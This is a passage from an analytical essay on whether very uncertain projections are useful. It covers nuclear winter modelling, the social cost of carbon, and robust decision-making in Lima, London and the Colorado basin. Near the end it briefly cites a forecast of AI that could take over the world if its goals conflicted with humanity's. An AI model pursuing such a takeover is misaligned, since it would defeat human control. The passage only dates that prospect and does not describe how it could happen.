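Turco and colleagues found that several inputs had changed a lot but that the changes largely cancelled out. Recounting only the timber would have made the danger seem much smaller than TTAPS had estimated, while measuring only the soot would have made it seem larger. An input's EVPPI describes how much uncertainty measuring it should remove on average, so the first measurement may not bring the estimate closer to the truth.

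The range narrowed only slightly, but it was now based on measurements and on climate models that included seasons and oceans. The research also found that soot could disrupt the monsoon rains and severely damage the ozone layer over the Northern Hemisphere. Earlier studies, including TTAPS, had already predicted that a nuclear war would harm the ozone layer, but the finding that soot could severely damage it was new.

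These scientists were reassessing their own theory, and others were less convinced that little had changed. *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (Scouras, Ice and Proper, 2024), a history from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, notes that many studies in the 1980s predicted large effects but some predicted much smaller ones, partly because they started from different assumptions.

### The revival and the dispute over soot

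Research on nuclear winter nearly stopped when the Cold War ended. It revived in 2007, when several of the original scientists and new colleagues modelled a war between India and Pakistan. They found that even this could cool the whole world, though not enough to count as a nuclear winter. When they modelled a war between the United States and Russia again, they still projected a cooling at least as great as in the coldest part of the last ice age, although the arsenals were much smaller than in the 1980s.

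Most newer studies of regional wars agreed that the effects would be global. The main exception was a 2018 study from Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons design laboratory, in which Jon Reisner and colleagues modelled the fires in detail and found negligible effects on climate. Alan Robock and two colleagues, who expected global effects, published a critical comment the next year.

The two groups disagree mainly about whether a large quantity of soot would reach the upper atmosphere. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, finds broad agreement that the world would cool substantially if it did. In the lower atmosphere, rain and snow remove soot within days or weeks. The stratosphere has almost no rain, so soot can stay there for years. Soot also absorbs sunlight and warms the air around it, which may lift it still higher.

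Other researchers have estimated the resulting effects on oceans, fisheries, crops and trade. Some assume a quantity of soot instead of modelling the war and the fires. Lili Xia and colleagues (2022) used this approach to estimate how many people would starve at different quantities of soot. Their results are useful whoever is right about the fires, because readers can look at the estimate for the amount of soot they expect. But these are projections in the strict sense, conditional on a given quantity of soot already being in the stratosphere, and further work on crops will not settle how it would get there.

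### The review of 2025

In legislation for fiscal 2021, Congress asked for a new assessment. The result was the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). It divides the problem into six stages, which National Academies staff listed at its release:

1. how the combatants use their weapons, and what the explosions do;
2. the fires and what they emit;
3. how high the smoke rises and where it goes;
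4. the effects on the climate and the rest of the physical environment;
5. the effects on ecosystems;
6. the effects on societies and economies.

The committee did no modelling of its own and did not estimate the consequences of any particular war. It proposed four scenarios for others to use, involving 2,000 warheads, 400, 150 and one. These assume that countries would use about half of their weapons, whereas some earlier studies assumed that they would use all. Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects* reports that committee members said at the launch that only the larger scenarios were likely to put enough particles into the stratosphere for global effects. Whether the smaller ones would do so, they said, would depend on the circumstances.

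Each stage adds uncertainty to the one before. To see how much this matters for research, suppose that the stages simply multiply and that errors in one are unrelated to errors in another. Suppose also, to take invented figures, that the fires are uncertain by a factor of 10 in either direction and each of the other five stages by a factor of 2, as 90% intervals on a bell curve of the logarithm. The final result is then uncertain by a factor of

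exp(√((ln 10)² + 5 × (ln 2)²)) ≈ 16

in either direction. If researchers learned everything about the fires, this would fall to about 5. If they learned everything about the other five stages and nothing about the fires, it would still be 10.

Real stages do not multiply so neatly. The committee notes that once smoke is thick enough, adding more may block little more light, so large errors in the quantity of smoke may sometimes matter less than this arithmetic suggests. But the arithmetic still shows why a funder needs a ranking of the stages as well as a list of unknowns.

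The committee judged that scientists understand the climate system relatively well, but know much less about how a war would be fought, how cities burn, and how ecosystems and people would respond. It called for maps of flammable material in cities and suburbs, measurements of the soot and gases that urban fires emit, and fire models detailed enough to include rubble and tall buildings. It also asked climate modellers to test a range of smoke heights instead of assuming one.

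Its broadest recommendation was a series of model intercomparisons, in which several groups run their models on the same inputs. Each exercise would set upper and lower limits for its stage, and the groups studying the next stage would all start from those limits. If two groups then disagreed about crops, they would know the cause was their crop models, not the smoke they had assumed. Climate scientists have used such exercises for decades to find out why their models differ.

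Yet the committee declined to say which research should come first. It marked some recommendations as key, but the National Academies "does not offer an explicit scheme" for prioritizing them, because so many disciplines and agencies are involved. This weakens the claim that uncertain models direct research. After four decades, nuclear winter modellers can identify the weakest parts of their models but cannot say how much a dollar spent on each would be worth. To estimate that, they would first need to name a decision, as Straub and colleagues did for the Danube, and the committee did not have one. It observed that the need for policy is greatest where uncertainty is also greatest.

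### Whether the laboratories' interests affect their judgement

Ross, a doctoral candidate in history at Georgetown University, thinks the uncertainty comes partly from who employs the scientists. Scientists at universities and civilian research centres have generally found that nuclear war could be disastrous for the climate, while most of the doubts have come from the weapons laboratories. He argues that these laboratories benefit from a strategy in which the United States could strike first. Severe nuclear winter would make that strategy absurd, he says, because the attacker's own people would starve even if nobody fired back. He also complains that civilian scientists learn of the laboratories' work from conferences and publications rather than through collaboration.

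The laboratories' scientists have described their position as cautious. Edward Teller of Lawrence Livermore, the most famous critic in the 1980s, did not directly deny that nuclear war might cool the climate, but he argued that there were too many uncertainties for anyone to know, and called Sagan a "propagandizer". In 2023 Manvendra Dubey, a climate scientist at Los Alamos, told the National Academies' committee that the subject had implications for national security and that scientists needed to be "very even handed" about it. Ross replies that favouring the milder result whatever the evidence is no more even-handed than favouring the worst.

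A few spoken sentences from one scientist are weak evidence for a claim about the aims of whole laboratories, though the point about evidence is fair. Ross concedes that neither side has been politically neutral and that criticism of the civilian scientists is often reasonable. Sagan clearly had a policy to promote.

A 1983 internal study at Lawrence Livermore projected that a full-scale war could cool the continents by up to 30°C and cut sunlight by 90% or more, according to a National Security Archive text reposted by Portside (2024). Working at a weapons laboratory did not stop these scientists from reaching an alarming result. But the study came to public notice only recently, and in the meantime the laboratory's best-known scientist was telling the public how little anyone could know. Both defenders of the laboratories and followers of Ross could therefore cite the study.

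A scientist's source of funding is a reason to check the work, but it isn't evidence of how much soot reaches the stratosphere. The two camps could answer that question, at least in part, by running their fire models on the same city with the same fuel and weather. One difficulty is that the National Academies want the National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees the weapons laboratories, to coordinate some of the new fire research.

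The United Nations is preparing an assessment of its own, its first since 1988. The General Assembly asked for it in December 2024. China was the only nuclear-armed state to vote in favour, and the United States abstained. Ross wrote in October 2025 that the panel was due to report in 2027.

### Whether any alarming model could make the same defence

This defence is suspicious because it works so well for a model with such poor numbers. If events contradict a modeller's projection, he can reply that he only meant to show a possibility. If critics find his evidence weak, he can agree and ask for more research funding. And if a model has enough unmeasured inputs, he can usually find some combination of values for them that produces a catastrophe.

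This defence does not cover every model, because a claim that something is possible can be false. During the Manhattan Project, Teller worried that the heat of a nuclear explosion might set off a chain reaction in the nitrogen of the atmosphere and burn the whole planet. Physicists could examine this hazard because it had a definite mechanism, and later explosions did not ignite the air. The Los Alamos study presents the same kind of challenge. If smoke from a regional war stays low enough for rain to remove it, it cannot cause global famine by that route, even if the models of the later stages are sound.

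A projected catastrophe is weak evidence of a hazard if it appears only when every input takes its worst value. SCOPE, the international scientific committee that assessed nuclear winter in the mid-1980s, tried to take a "middle ground" between minimum and worst cases. This approach makes it more persuasive when it concludes that the indirect effects of a large nuclear war might do more harm worldwide than the explosions themselves.

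Four questions can help a funder separate useful models from merely frightening ones. Did the model identify a hazard that people had not recognised? Did its makers say which measurement would narrow the range most? Did anyone make that measurement? Did any decision change as a result? A new model can be judged only on the first two questions, but for one that is decades old, the answer to all four should be yes.

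Nuclear winter projections have been very successful at revealing hazards. Even scientists at the Pentagon admitted that smoke had gone virtually unnoticed. Crutzen and Birks deserve some of the credit, and their estimate was much simpler than the models that followed, which suggests that a rough calculation is sometimes enough to find a hazard. Later modellers who only repeated the result with a better computer did not reveal a new hazard, but those who found that soot could severely damage the ozone layer, or showed that a regional war might matter, did identify something new.

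The record on measurement is poorer. Scientists identified the right quantities early, and in the 1980s they surveyed fuel and ran laboratory burns. But GAO listed smoke production among the main unknowns in 1986, and in 2025 the National Academies still described soot emissions from fires as highly uncertain and asked for field measurements in urban and suburban areas. Researchers can't burn a city as an experiment, but they could have measured far more accidental fires in those 39 years.

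The hardest claim to support is that the projections changed any decisions outside research. In 1985 the Pentagon told Congress that the possible effects on climate "only strengthen" the existing policy of preventing nuclear war through deterrence. It warned against relaxing that policy in the hope that fear of a nuclear winter would restrain the Soviet leadership. The next year, GAO found that the administration considered any policy change premature. Officials did take the hazard seriously enough to study it. The National Security Archive (2022) has published a 1988 interagency study that projected severe disruption of food production. The Archive also records that President Reagan called nuclear winter "theoretically possible". The projections may have had more influence elsewhere. Ross believes that Mikhail Gorbachev took them much more seriously than Reagan did, and reports that they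 were an important argument for the countries that signed the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. But most of those countries had other good reasons to oppose nuclear weapons.

If the Pentagon was right that deterrence was the best policy with or without a nuclear winter, then measuring soot could not improve that decision, just as measuring indirect flood damage could not improve the decision about the basin on the Danube once the discount rate had fallen. Critics like Sagan disagreed and thought the size of the arsenals should have depended on whether a war would cause a nuclear winter. Other decisions have less to do with deterrence. A government far from any likely war still has to decide how much grain to store, and the right amount could depend heavily on how much soot burning cities would send into the stratosphere.

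## The case that very uncertain projections mislead their users

Carl Sagan treated the first nuclear winter model as a warning, but he also used it to argue for a limit on the world's arsenals, an argument that required better numbers than the model could supply. Critics of very uncertain projections think this is very common. Modellers may offer a figure as a rough guide, but other people then use it for purposes it cannot support.

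Robert Pindyck, one of the economists who responded to Weitzman on fat tails, has made this case against integrated assessment models, which combine a simple model of the climate with a model of the world economy. The US government has used such models to estimate the social cost of carbon, the dollar value of the harm from emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide. If the estimate is $40, a rule that cuts emissions for $30 a ton is worth adopting, but one that costs $50 a ton needs other benefits to justify it.

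### Pindyck's objections

Pindyck (2013), in *Climate Change Policy*, calls these models "close to useless" for policy analysis. His main target is the damage function, the formula that converts warming into lost output. In Nordhaus's model, T degrees of warming multiplies the output that the world would otherwise have had by

1 / (1 + π₁T + π₂T²).

Pindyck says that no economic theory implies this formula and that no data can determine π₁ and π₂, because nobody has observed what 5°C of warming does to an economy over several decades. Modellers pick values that give losses of a few percent at 2 to 4°C, in line with common opinion. Nordhaus cited an IPCC statement that 4°C of warming could cost 1 to 5% of world output, but the IPCC had taken those numbers from a survey of models like his.

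The choice of formula matters most where there is least evidence. Pindyck asks what would happen if someone preferred T³ to T². To take invented numbers, suppose that π₁ is zero and that both versions give a loss of 3% at 3°C. At 2°C they give losses of 1.4% and 0.9%, which would be very hard to tell apart in economic data. At 6°C they give losses of 11% and 20%. (Critics of the model behind AI 2027, an AI scenario by Kokotajlo and others, have objected to the shape of its growth curve on similar grounds.)

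Modellers often handle uncertain inputs with Monte Carlo simulation, in which they give each input a probability distribution and run the model thousands of times with randomly drawn values. Pindyck (2015) argues in *The Use and Misuse of Models for Climate Policy* that these distributions are as arbitrary as the model's formula. In earlier work, he took three plausible distributions for future warming, all with the same mean and variance, and found that they gave very different answers about how much people should pay to prevent it. The interval produced by the simulation also doesn't account for the possibility that the formula is wrong.

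Pindyck also thinks that using the models to set policy is in some ways dishonest, because it gives an opinion "a veneer of scientific legitimacy". He compares them to the *Limits to Growth* models of the 1970s, which projected economic decline as the world ran out of resources. In his view, those models attached numbers to a simple argument that ignored how rising prices lead people to use less of a scarce material and look for substitutes. People trusted them partly because it took a computer to solve them. Pindyck concedes that climate economists try much harder to base their equations on science, but he thinks they oversell the results.

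### Whether anyone can draw conclusions about urgency

Nicholas Stern's 2007 review for the British government called for immediate and drastic cuts in emissions, consistent with a social cost of carbon above $200 a ton. In 2011 Nordhaus put the figure at about $11. Pindyck blames the gap mostly on the discount rate, the yearly rate at which an analyst marks down future losses to compare them with costs today. He thinks the two men would have reached similar figures if they had used the same assumptions.

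In *Climate Models as Economic Guides* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2015), Andrea Saltelli and three colleagues report that once they accounted for all the uncertainties in Stern's analysis, the range of possible damage was too wide to support any meaningful conclusion about the urgency of acting now. They say the same of Nordhaus's conclusion that action could wait.

They also distrust the ranges that modellers publish. In the IPCC's 2007 report, projections from 12 climate models for England's summer rainfall late this century ranged from a 60% fall to a 10% rise. They argue that even this range may be too narrow, because the models probably share mistakes. They object to people presenting the numbers as evidence for a particular policy, but not to scholars using models to understand the climate or the economy.

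Saltelli and colleagues' conclusion about urgency is too sweeping. As with the leaking dump, much depends on the price. A measure that costs $5 a ton is worth taking at both Nordhaus's figure and Stern's, and one that costs $500 is not worth taking at either. The two men disagree about measures that cost between $11 and $200, and Saltelli and colleagues have a good case that the models cannot settle that disagreement. They add that theory and observation give strong reasons to act on climate change. But a government that agrees still has to decide how much to spend, and it cannot do that without some view, even an unstated one, of how bad the damage will be.

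### The official American figure

The United States has made policy both with and without an official estimate of the social cost of carbon. *Integrated Assessment Models and the Social Cost of Carbon* (Metcalf and Stock, 2017), the main reply to Pindyck, recounts the early history. In 2006 the agency that sets fuel economy standards gave no value to reducing carbon dioxide emissions from light trucks because it considered the benefit "too uncertain". Two years later a federal appeals court ruled that this was arbitrary and that the value was "certainly not zero".

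Agencies then chose their own figures. The fuel economy agency proposed $7 a ton, the average of $14 for worldwide damage and $0 for damage to the United States. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published several estimates in 2008 without endorsing any. Its estimates at a 3% discount rate were $40 a ton for worldwide damage and $1 for damage to the United States.

In 2009 the Obama administration set up an interagency working group to agree on one set of numbers. The group ran three published models, including Nordhaus's, under five scenarios for population, growth and emissions. It ran each combination 10,000 times with random values for climate sensitivity, for a total of 150,000 runs at each of three discount rates. It reported the average at each rate, and the 95th percentile at the 3% rate to give some idea of the worst outcomes.

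The table gives the group's figures and some later ones, which come from the Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025).

| Estimate | Whose losses count | Discount rate | Dollars per ton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working group, 2010 | The world's | 5%, 3%, 2.5% | 7, 26, 42 |
| Working group, 2016 | The world's | 5%, 3%, 2.5% | 12, 42, 62 |
| EPA, 2019 | Americans' | 7%, 3% | 1, 8 |
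| Working group, 2021 | The world's | 2.5% | 89 |
| EPA, 2023 | The world's | 2.5%, 1.5% | 140, 380 |

The 2010 and 2016 rows are for a ton emitted in 2020, in 2007 dollars. The 2019 row is in 2016 dollars. The last two rows are for a ton emitted in 2030, in 2020 dollars.

President Trump disbanded the working group in 2017, President Biden re-established it in 2021, and Trump disbanded it again on the first day of his second term. His order, *Unleashing American Energy* (2025), withdrew the group's estimates and sent agencies back to guidance from 2003, which recommended discount rates of 3% and 7% and a focus on domestic effects. That May, Jeffrey Clark, then the acting head of the White House office that reviews regulations, went further in *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154* (2025). He wrote that the government no longer had a uniform estimate, and told agencies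 that where court rulings oblige them to quantify emissions, they should not put a dollar value on the damage.

### What came from science and what from values

In the simplest version that economists use, the discount rate is

R = δ + ηg,

where g is the yearly growth in consumption per person, η measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer, and δ is the amount by which the analyst marks down people's welfare for each year that it lies in the future. Stern set δ close to zero for ethical reasons and η at 1. Nordhaus, who wanted to match the returns that investors actually get, used 1.5% and 2. If consumption grows by 2% a year, Stern's rate is about 2% and Nordhaus's is 5.5%. Damage of $100 a century from now then counts as about $14 today for Stern and 47 cents for Nordhaus.

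In the working group's 2016 figures, halving the discount rate from 5% to 2.5% multiplies the social cost of carbon by five, with the same models and scenarios. Counting only American losses reduced it by a similar factor. The EPA's figure of $8 in 2019 was roughly a sixth of the working group's global figure at the same discount rate, after adjusting for inflation.

Newer models made less difference. Between 2010 and 2016 they raised the figure at a 3% discount rate from $26 to $42. Between 2021 and 2023 the figure at 2.5% rose from $89 to $140, though this only roughly indicates the effect of the models because the EPA also changed its discounting method. Both increases were around 60%. So the official number moved between administrations mainly because they disagreed about how much weight to give the future and whether to count harm to foreigners.

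These questions are partly factual. Future growth is a matter of fact, and so are returns in financial markets, although those returns don't show how a government ought to treat people who haven't been born. A government that decides to count only harm to Americans still has to estimate their share of the damage. That share is a fortieth in the EPA's 2008 figures, while its 2019 figure implies about a sixth. Some economists argue that Americans also suffer indirectly from damage abroad, or that American cuts encourage other countries to make their own.

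Scientific uncertainty was also large, though it changed the official figure less. In 2009 a National Research Council committee concluded that the social cost of carbon could be anywhere from $1 to $100 a ton. According to Metcalf and Stock, assuming greater damage multiplied the committee's figure by ten at every discount rate, and lowering the rate from 4.5% to 1.5% also multiplied it by ten.

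Even if scientists knew the damage exactly, an estimate of "$1 to $100" would still leave a tenfold range until people agreed on a discount rate. A reader who sees only "$1 to $100" will probably think the whole range reflects a lack of knowledge and may expect research to narrow it. This supports the claim that such ranges mislead, although the working group avoided the problem by giving separate figures for each discount rate.

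### How people used the figure

Critics of wide ranges say that users ignore the range and remember the central number. In 2014 a carbon tax bill in Congress proposed a fee of $42 a ton, and its sponsors said they had used the Obama administration's central estimate. When the White House dropped the figures in 2025, Chemnick described the abandoned metric as $190 a ton in *White House bars agencies from using social cost of carbon* (2025), although the EPA's 2023 estimates covered a wide range. Neither example proves that anyone misunderstood the uncertainty, because a tax has to be a single number and a news report has little room for a table. Experiments on how people read ranges are better evidence.

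Users often insist on a number. Issues in Science and Technology retells a story from the economist Kenneth Arrow, who worked on weather forecasting during the Second World War. Statisticians found that forecasts a month ahead were no better than chance, and the forecasters asked to stop making them. They heard back that the commanding general knew the forecasts were no good but needed them "for planning purposes". Modellers can't do much by attaching careful warnings to their results when a user already knows the results are unreliable and wants them anyway.

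Politicians may also choose whichever part of the range suits them. The record is consistent with this, since administrations that wanted stricter climate rules used higher figures for the social cost of carbon, and the first Trump administration, which wanted looser rules, used lower ones. The Congressional Research Service says the lower figures played a role in repealing or revising several earlier rules. But as of 2017, Metcalf and Stock knew of no major regulation in which the social cost of carbon had been the deciding factor. If they were right, officials had mostly used it to support rules they would have adopted anyway. Pindyck could say this is what he means by a veneer, but it also limits the harm a wrong number could have done.

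Pindyck's most serious accusation is that modellers can choose inputs to get the answer they want. He says that a "judicious choice" of inputs could make any of the three official models give a figure from a few dollars to several hundred. This shows only that modellers could cheat. Stern and Nordhaus gave reasons for their discount rates, and anyone could see the rates and object to them. The working group never claimed that its 3% rate was correct, and Pindyck himself says it chose that rate because all its members could accept it.

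Hidden choices are more worrying than the discount rate. The group gave the three models equal weight without explaining why one of them, FUND, consistently produced much lower damage estimates than the other two. Metcalf and Stock, who defend the group, call the differences striking and say the group should have looked into them. Someone who wanted a lower figure could have argued for giving FUND more weight, and few people outside the field would have noticed.

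### Money, and whether officials read forecasts

Saltelli and colleagues wonder whether the time and money spent on climate modelling would do more good elsewhere, but they give no figures. A former spending-policy lead at the British Treasury is blunter about forecasting in general, saying that funders have spent tens of millions on forecasting platforms and research reports that hardly any decision-maker reads. The former lead asked dozens of policy officials about such reports. Most laughed and said they had no time, and some had never heard of the platforms. By this account, senior officials often don't know which risks they should be thinking about, so they haven't asked for a precise probability of a well-defined event. If someone put a bare percentage into advice for a minister, other civil servants would probably send it back as too technical.

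This is useful testimony from someone who has seen how advice reaches ministers. But the writer had tried to raise money to train officials to use forecasts, and funders paid for more research instead, which gives the writer a reason to see that research as a waste. The officials were also not a random sample. A controlled study would be much stronger evidence, for example one that gave forecasts to only some policy teams and then compared all the teams' decisions.

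The social cost of carbon is a partial counterexample. American agencies used it in their analyses for years because the White House budget office had made it the official value. In 2014, a federal judge overturned a coal-mining lease in Colorado partly because officials had left it out. Whether officials use a projection may therefore depend less on its accuracy than on whether they are required to.

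The former Treasury lead doesn't want to get rid of numbers either. Two people whose estimates are 40 percentage points apart can see that they disagree, which they might not have noticed if both had said "likely". A market analyst with more than ten years' experience agrees that the useful part of a forecast is the chance to question the forecaster about its assumptions. But the analyst says clients lose interest if a forecaster won't give a headline figure because the plausible range covers four orders of magnitude. The pressure to mislead may therefore come from clients as much as from modellers.

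### What takes the place of the model

Defenders of the climate models reply that a government that stops using them still needs some estimate of the damage. Metcalf and Stock point out that if an agency leaves climate damage out of a rule's costs and benefits, the total is the same as if the damage were zero. They think zero is the one value the evidence clearly rules out. Uncertainty may be a reason for a more cautious policy or, in some economic models, a more aggressive one, but it doesn't justify moving the estimate towards zero.

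Clark's memorandum is a good test of this reply because it uses the critics' argument. It says that the uncertainties are "too great" and that dollar figures would mislead the public. Some of the uncertainties it lists, such as discount rates and future growth, also worry Pindyck. Another is whether human emissions are changing the climate at all, which the IPCC regards as settled. The memorandum also warns against weighing uncertain dollar figures against "more concrete" costs, so the calculation includes the costs of a climate rule but leaves out its main benefit. An agency could still describe the damage in words, but the memorandum tells agencies to limit their analysis of emissions to what the law requires.

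Pindyck drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same doubts. He compares cutting emissions to buying insurance against a catastrophe. In 2013 he saw a case for using the working group's figure, then $21 or $33 a ton, as a rough starting point for a carbon tax that Congress could adjust later. This is hard to reconcile with his claim that the models are close to useless, unless he cares less about the number than about getting people to accept that emissions have a cost.

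His long-term alternative is to ask experts about catastrophes directly. For example, they might give a 20% chance that climate change will cut world output by 10% in fifty years' time, a 10% chance of a 30% cut and a 5% chance of a 50% cut. The expected loss is 7.5% of output. An analyst would discount the loss to the present and divide it by the total cut in emissions needed to prevent it, which gives a rough social cost of carbon.

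Metcalf and Stock object that this seems to bar experts from using integrated assessment models, which would exclude many of the people who know most. But Pindyck says in his 2015 paper that experts may base their opinions on the models. Metcalf and Stock's stronger objections are that panels tend to include a balance of opinions rather than the best scientists, and that a model's calculations are easier for others to repeat.

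Pindyck's method also keeps the problem he complains about most, which is that the answer depends on the discount rate. A loss fifty years away counts for seven times as much at a 1% rate as at 5%. He admits this and suggests trying several rates. But his model is much smaller, and anyone can see its three probabilities and argue about them, which is a real advantage over a damage function that few readers will ever look at.

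Weyant (2017), in *Some Contributions of Integrated Assessment Models of Global Climate Change*, argues that much of the uncertainty comes from incomplete scientific understanding rather than from how people build the models. If so, simplifying the models will not make them more accurate. Metcalf and Stock expect research to improve the damage functions, but most of the new data they describe come from short-run weather and the relatively small warming so far. Pindyck's objection still stands for large warming. Simulation cannot show whether 6°C would reduce output by 11% or 20%, so a policy that depends on the answer needs some other justification.

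## The case for testing plans against many futures instead of predicting one

A government has to choose a climate policy even if no model can predict how much damage 6°C of warming would do. Planners who work under deep uncertainty think the government should start with the policies it is considering and ask what would make each one fail.

This idea grew out of an argument at RAND, an American research institute where analysts in the 1980s built detailed computer simulations of combat. In April 1982 Argentina seized the Falkland Islands, and Britain sent a task force on a two-month voyage to retake them. Everyone knew which forces each side had, so colleagues who distrusted the simulations challenged the modellers to predict the war. The modellers declined, saying their models gave insight, not predictions. The sceptics wondered how that insight could be useful if nobody could trust the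 predictions.

The planners' answer is that the sceptics set the wrong test. A British admiral needed to decide which ships to take and how to use them, and a model could help with that by showing how a plan might go wrong, for instance if the enemy's missiles worked better than expected. (Britain did lose a ship to an unexpectedly effective missile attack.)

### How robust decision-making works

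Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, turned this answer into a method called robust decision-making. They argue that any small set of stories about the distant future is bound to be wrong, and that a policy designed for the best guess may fail when something surprising happens. They also expand deep uncertainty to include disagreement about which outcomes are good, as well as about models and probabilities.

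An ordinary decision analyst asks everyone to agree on the probabilities and then ranks the options. Robust decision-making reverses the order:

1. Decision-makers and analysts list the candidate plans, the goals, the uncertain factors that nobody involved controls, and a model that connects them.
2. The analysts run every plan through hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions. Each combination is one "future".
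3. They search the results for the conditions in which each plan fails. Software helps by looking for a short description, such as "demand grows by half and the rivers shrink", that covers most of the failures and few of the successes.
4. People revise the plans to cope with those conditions, and the analysts test them again.
5. Everyone compares what each surviving plan gives up, such as money or performance in the more favourable futures.

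RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* describes testing plans against many futures as a cycle that people repeat until they settle on a plan. When Lempert and colleagues tried it on economic growth and the environment in the twenty-first century, they found no fixed plan was robust. They settled on a plan that could change as conditions changed, then searched for the futures in which even that plan did badly.

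The method has a political advantage too. Opponents of a policy often attack the forecast behind it, as Clark's memorandum did with the social cost of carbon, even though the policy might be sound under many other forecasts. If a plan works whether the climate is very sensitive to carbon dioxide or only slightly, people who disagree about how sensitive it is can still agree on the plan. More than twenty years later, Lempert still holds in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (2025) that pursuing predictions can be counterproductive and sometimes dangerous.

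### Lima's water supply

Lima has almost ten million people and gets about 6 millimetres of rain a year. Its water utility, SEDAPAL, was considering 14 projects, including reservoirs, tunnels and desalination plants, which would cost about $2.7 billion in total. It had planned for a single demand projection and assumed that river flows would follow past patterns. Kalra, Groves and colleagues (2015), in *Robust Decision-Making in the Water Sector*, tested the projects for the World Bank in 300 futures. Yearly demand in 2040 ranged from about 730 to 1,790 million cubic metres, and changes in river flow ranged from a 60% fall to a 90% rise. The utility counted its supply as reliable if it met at least 90% of demand 90% of the time.

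The existing system only just passed this test at the current demand of 855 million cubic metres. It failed in every future where demand exceeded about 920 million, however much water the rivers carried. SEDAPAL projected demand of 1,125 million for 2040, so it had to act unless its projection was much too high.

Analysts could combine the projects in more than 16,000 ways. The table shows the best combination at each of three budgets, assuming SEDAPAL could build any of them.

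| Budget (billion dollars) | Projects | Where supply is reliable |
|---|---|---|
| 1.24 | 6 | Where demand is near the utility's projection and the rivers flow as before, and in easier futures |
| 1.86 | 10 | A few more futures, with higher demand or lower flows |
| 2.48 | 12 | No further futures |

The last two projects, a reservoir and a desalination plant, did not make the difference between failure and success in any of the 300 futures. Both would serve the north of the city, where three other projects could already meet demand more cheaply. One reservoir that the best plans left out would have reduced the city's supply in dry futures, because it drew on the same river as a more effective treatment plant. Kalra and colleagues concluded that the utility could save 25% of its investment, more than $600 million, without losing reliability before 2040.

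In many futures, supply was unreliable even if the utility built every project. Demand in these futures was either much higher than projected, or somewhat higher while the rivers shrank. SEDAPAL wanted to look at its construction projects first, so the study had not tested ways of reducing demand, but these failures gave the utility a strong reason to consider them.

SEDAPAL might also be unable to build two of the most useful projects, which require the cooperation of other authorities. Without them, supply would be reliable only if demand stayed below the utility's projection. Spending more than 1.24 billion dollars on the remaining projects would then help in only one of 300 futures, so the money would be better spent on saving water.

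Lima was a fairly easy case because, at each budget, one combination of projects did at least as well as every other in all the futures, so nobody had to decide which futures were more likely. Choosing between six projects and ten is harder because the extra four cost about $600 million and help in only a few futures. That choice depends on how likely those futures are and how bad a water shortage would be.

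### Plans that change as evidence arrives

SEDAPAL did not have to make that choice at once. Kalra and colleagues recommended starting with the projects useful in any future, then watching demand, river flows and the obstacles to the difficult projects. Planners call these measurements signposts and use them to decide when to take the next step.

London's plan for tidal flooding works similarly. It benefits 1.42 million people and £321 billion of residential property, according to the Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach*. A ten-year review in 2021 found that sea level in the Thames estuary was rising faster than before and that flood defences were deteriorating faster because of climate change. The agency then brought two deadlines forward, according to its *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*. It now wants the defences upstream of the Thames Barrier adapted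 by 2050, 15 years earlier than planned, and a decision on how to replace the Barrier by 2040 instead of 2050. It has kept all the replacement options open until then.

The agency has avoided planning for only one sea level in 2100, but it still needs to forecast how much warning it will get. A plan to wait for the signal will fail if the sea rises faster than engineers can build.

Signposts can also mislead. In a study of the Colorado River for the US government and seven states, analysts simulated managers who bought more water-saving or supply measures whenever reservoir levels or the last five years of river flow fell below a trigger. Across more than 23,000 futures, these plans generally did better than doing nothing or buying everything at the start. But they tended to spend too little in the driest futures and too much in the wettest, because a few years of river flow don't reliably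 predict the next thirty.

### Regret

Analysts often compare plans by their regret, which is the difference between what a plan achieves in a given future and what the best available plan would have achieved there. Suppose a foundation must choose among three plans before it knows whether a technology will arrive early or late.

| Plan | Payoff if early | Payoff if late | Regret if early | Regret if late |
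|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| B | 0 | 12 | 10 | 0 |
| C | 7 | 9 | 3 | 3 |

Plan C is never the best plan in hindsight, but its largest regret is 3, compared with 10 for each of the others. A foundation that wants to minimize its largest regret will therefore choose C.

C also does well by expected payoff, the rule that Claxton defends. If p is the probability of early arrival, the expected payoffs are

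A: 2 + 8p  B: 12 − 12p  C: 9 − 2p.

C beats A if p is below 0.7 and beats B if p is above 0.3. A forecaster who moves the foundation's estimate from 0.4 to 0.6 changes its beliefs a great deal, but the foundation still chooses C. Suppose instead that the foundation starts at 0.5 and a study will move its estimate to either 0.2 or 0.8. The study is worth 1 unit, because the foundation would switch to B at 0.2 or A at 0.8 and gain that much on average. Perfect knowledge of the date would be worth 3 units.

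The example is favorable to the robust plan, however. Suppose that flexibility lowers C's payoff to 4 if the technology is early and 6 if it is late. C's regret is then 6 in both cases, which is still the smallest maximum of the three, but C no longer has the highest expected payoff at any probability. Tossing a coin between A and B would give the foundation an average of 5 if the technology is early and 7 if it is late, which is better than C in both futures. The loss in expected payoff can therefore outweigh the benefit of robustness, and a small maximum regret does not show whether it does.

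A plan's regret also depends on which other plans are on the list. If we add to the original table a plan D that pays 20 if the technology is early and nothing if it is late, the best possible early payoff becomes 20, and C's largest regret rises to 13. D's is 12 and A's is still 10, so the foundation should now choose A, although it preferred C before and has learned nothing new about either plan. If the foundation compared expected payoffs instead, adding D might make D the best choice, but it could never make A better than C.

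Practitioners of robust decision-making know about these problems, and few of them rely on the largest regret alone. More often, they look for a plan whose regret is tolerable in as many futures as possible, and they also show decision-makers its costs.

### Planning for early and late AI

Ord applies similar reasoning to AI in *Broad Timelines*. He forecasts the arrival of AI that could take over the world if its goals conflicted with ours and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years from now. He thinks most people should have a distribution of roughly this shape, because well-informed experts disagree so much and many are very unsure themselves.

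He divides Kokotajlo's forecast by American presidential terms to show why a single date is a poor basis for planning. The forecast gives a 28% chance that transformative AI will arrive during the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that, and 24% for later. The next term is the most likely, but by this forecast, someone who planned only for that term would have a 65% chance of being wrong.

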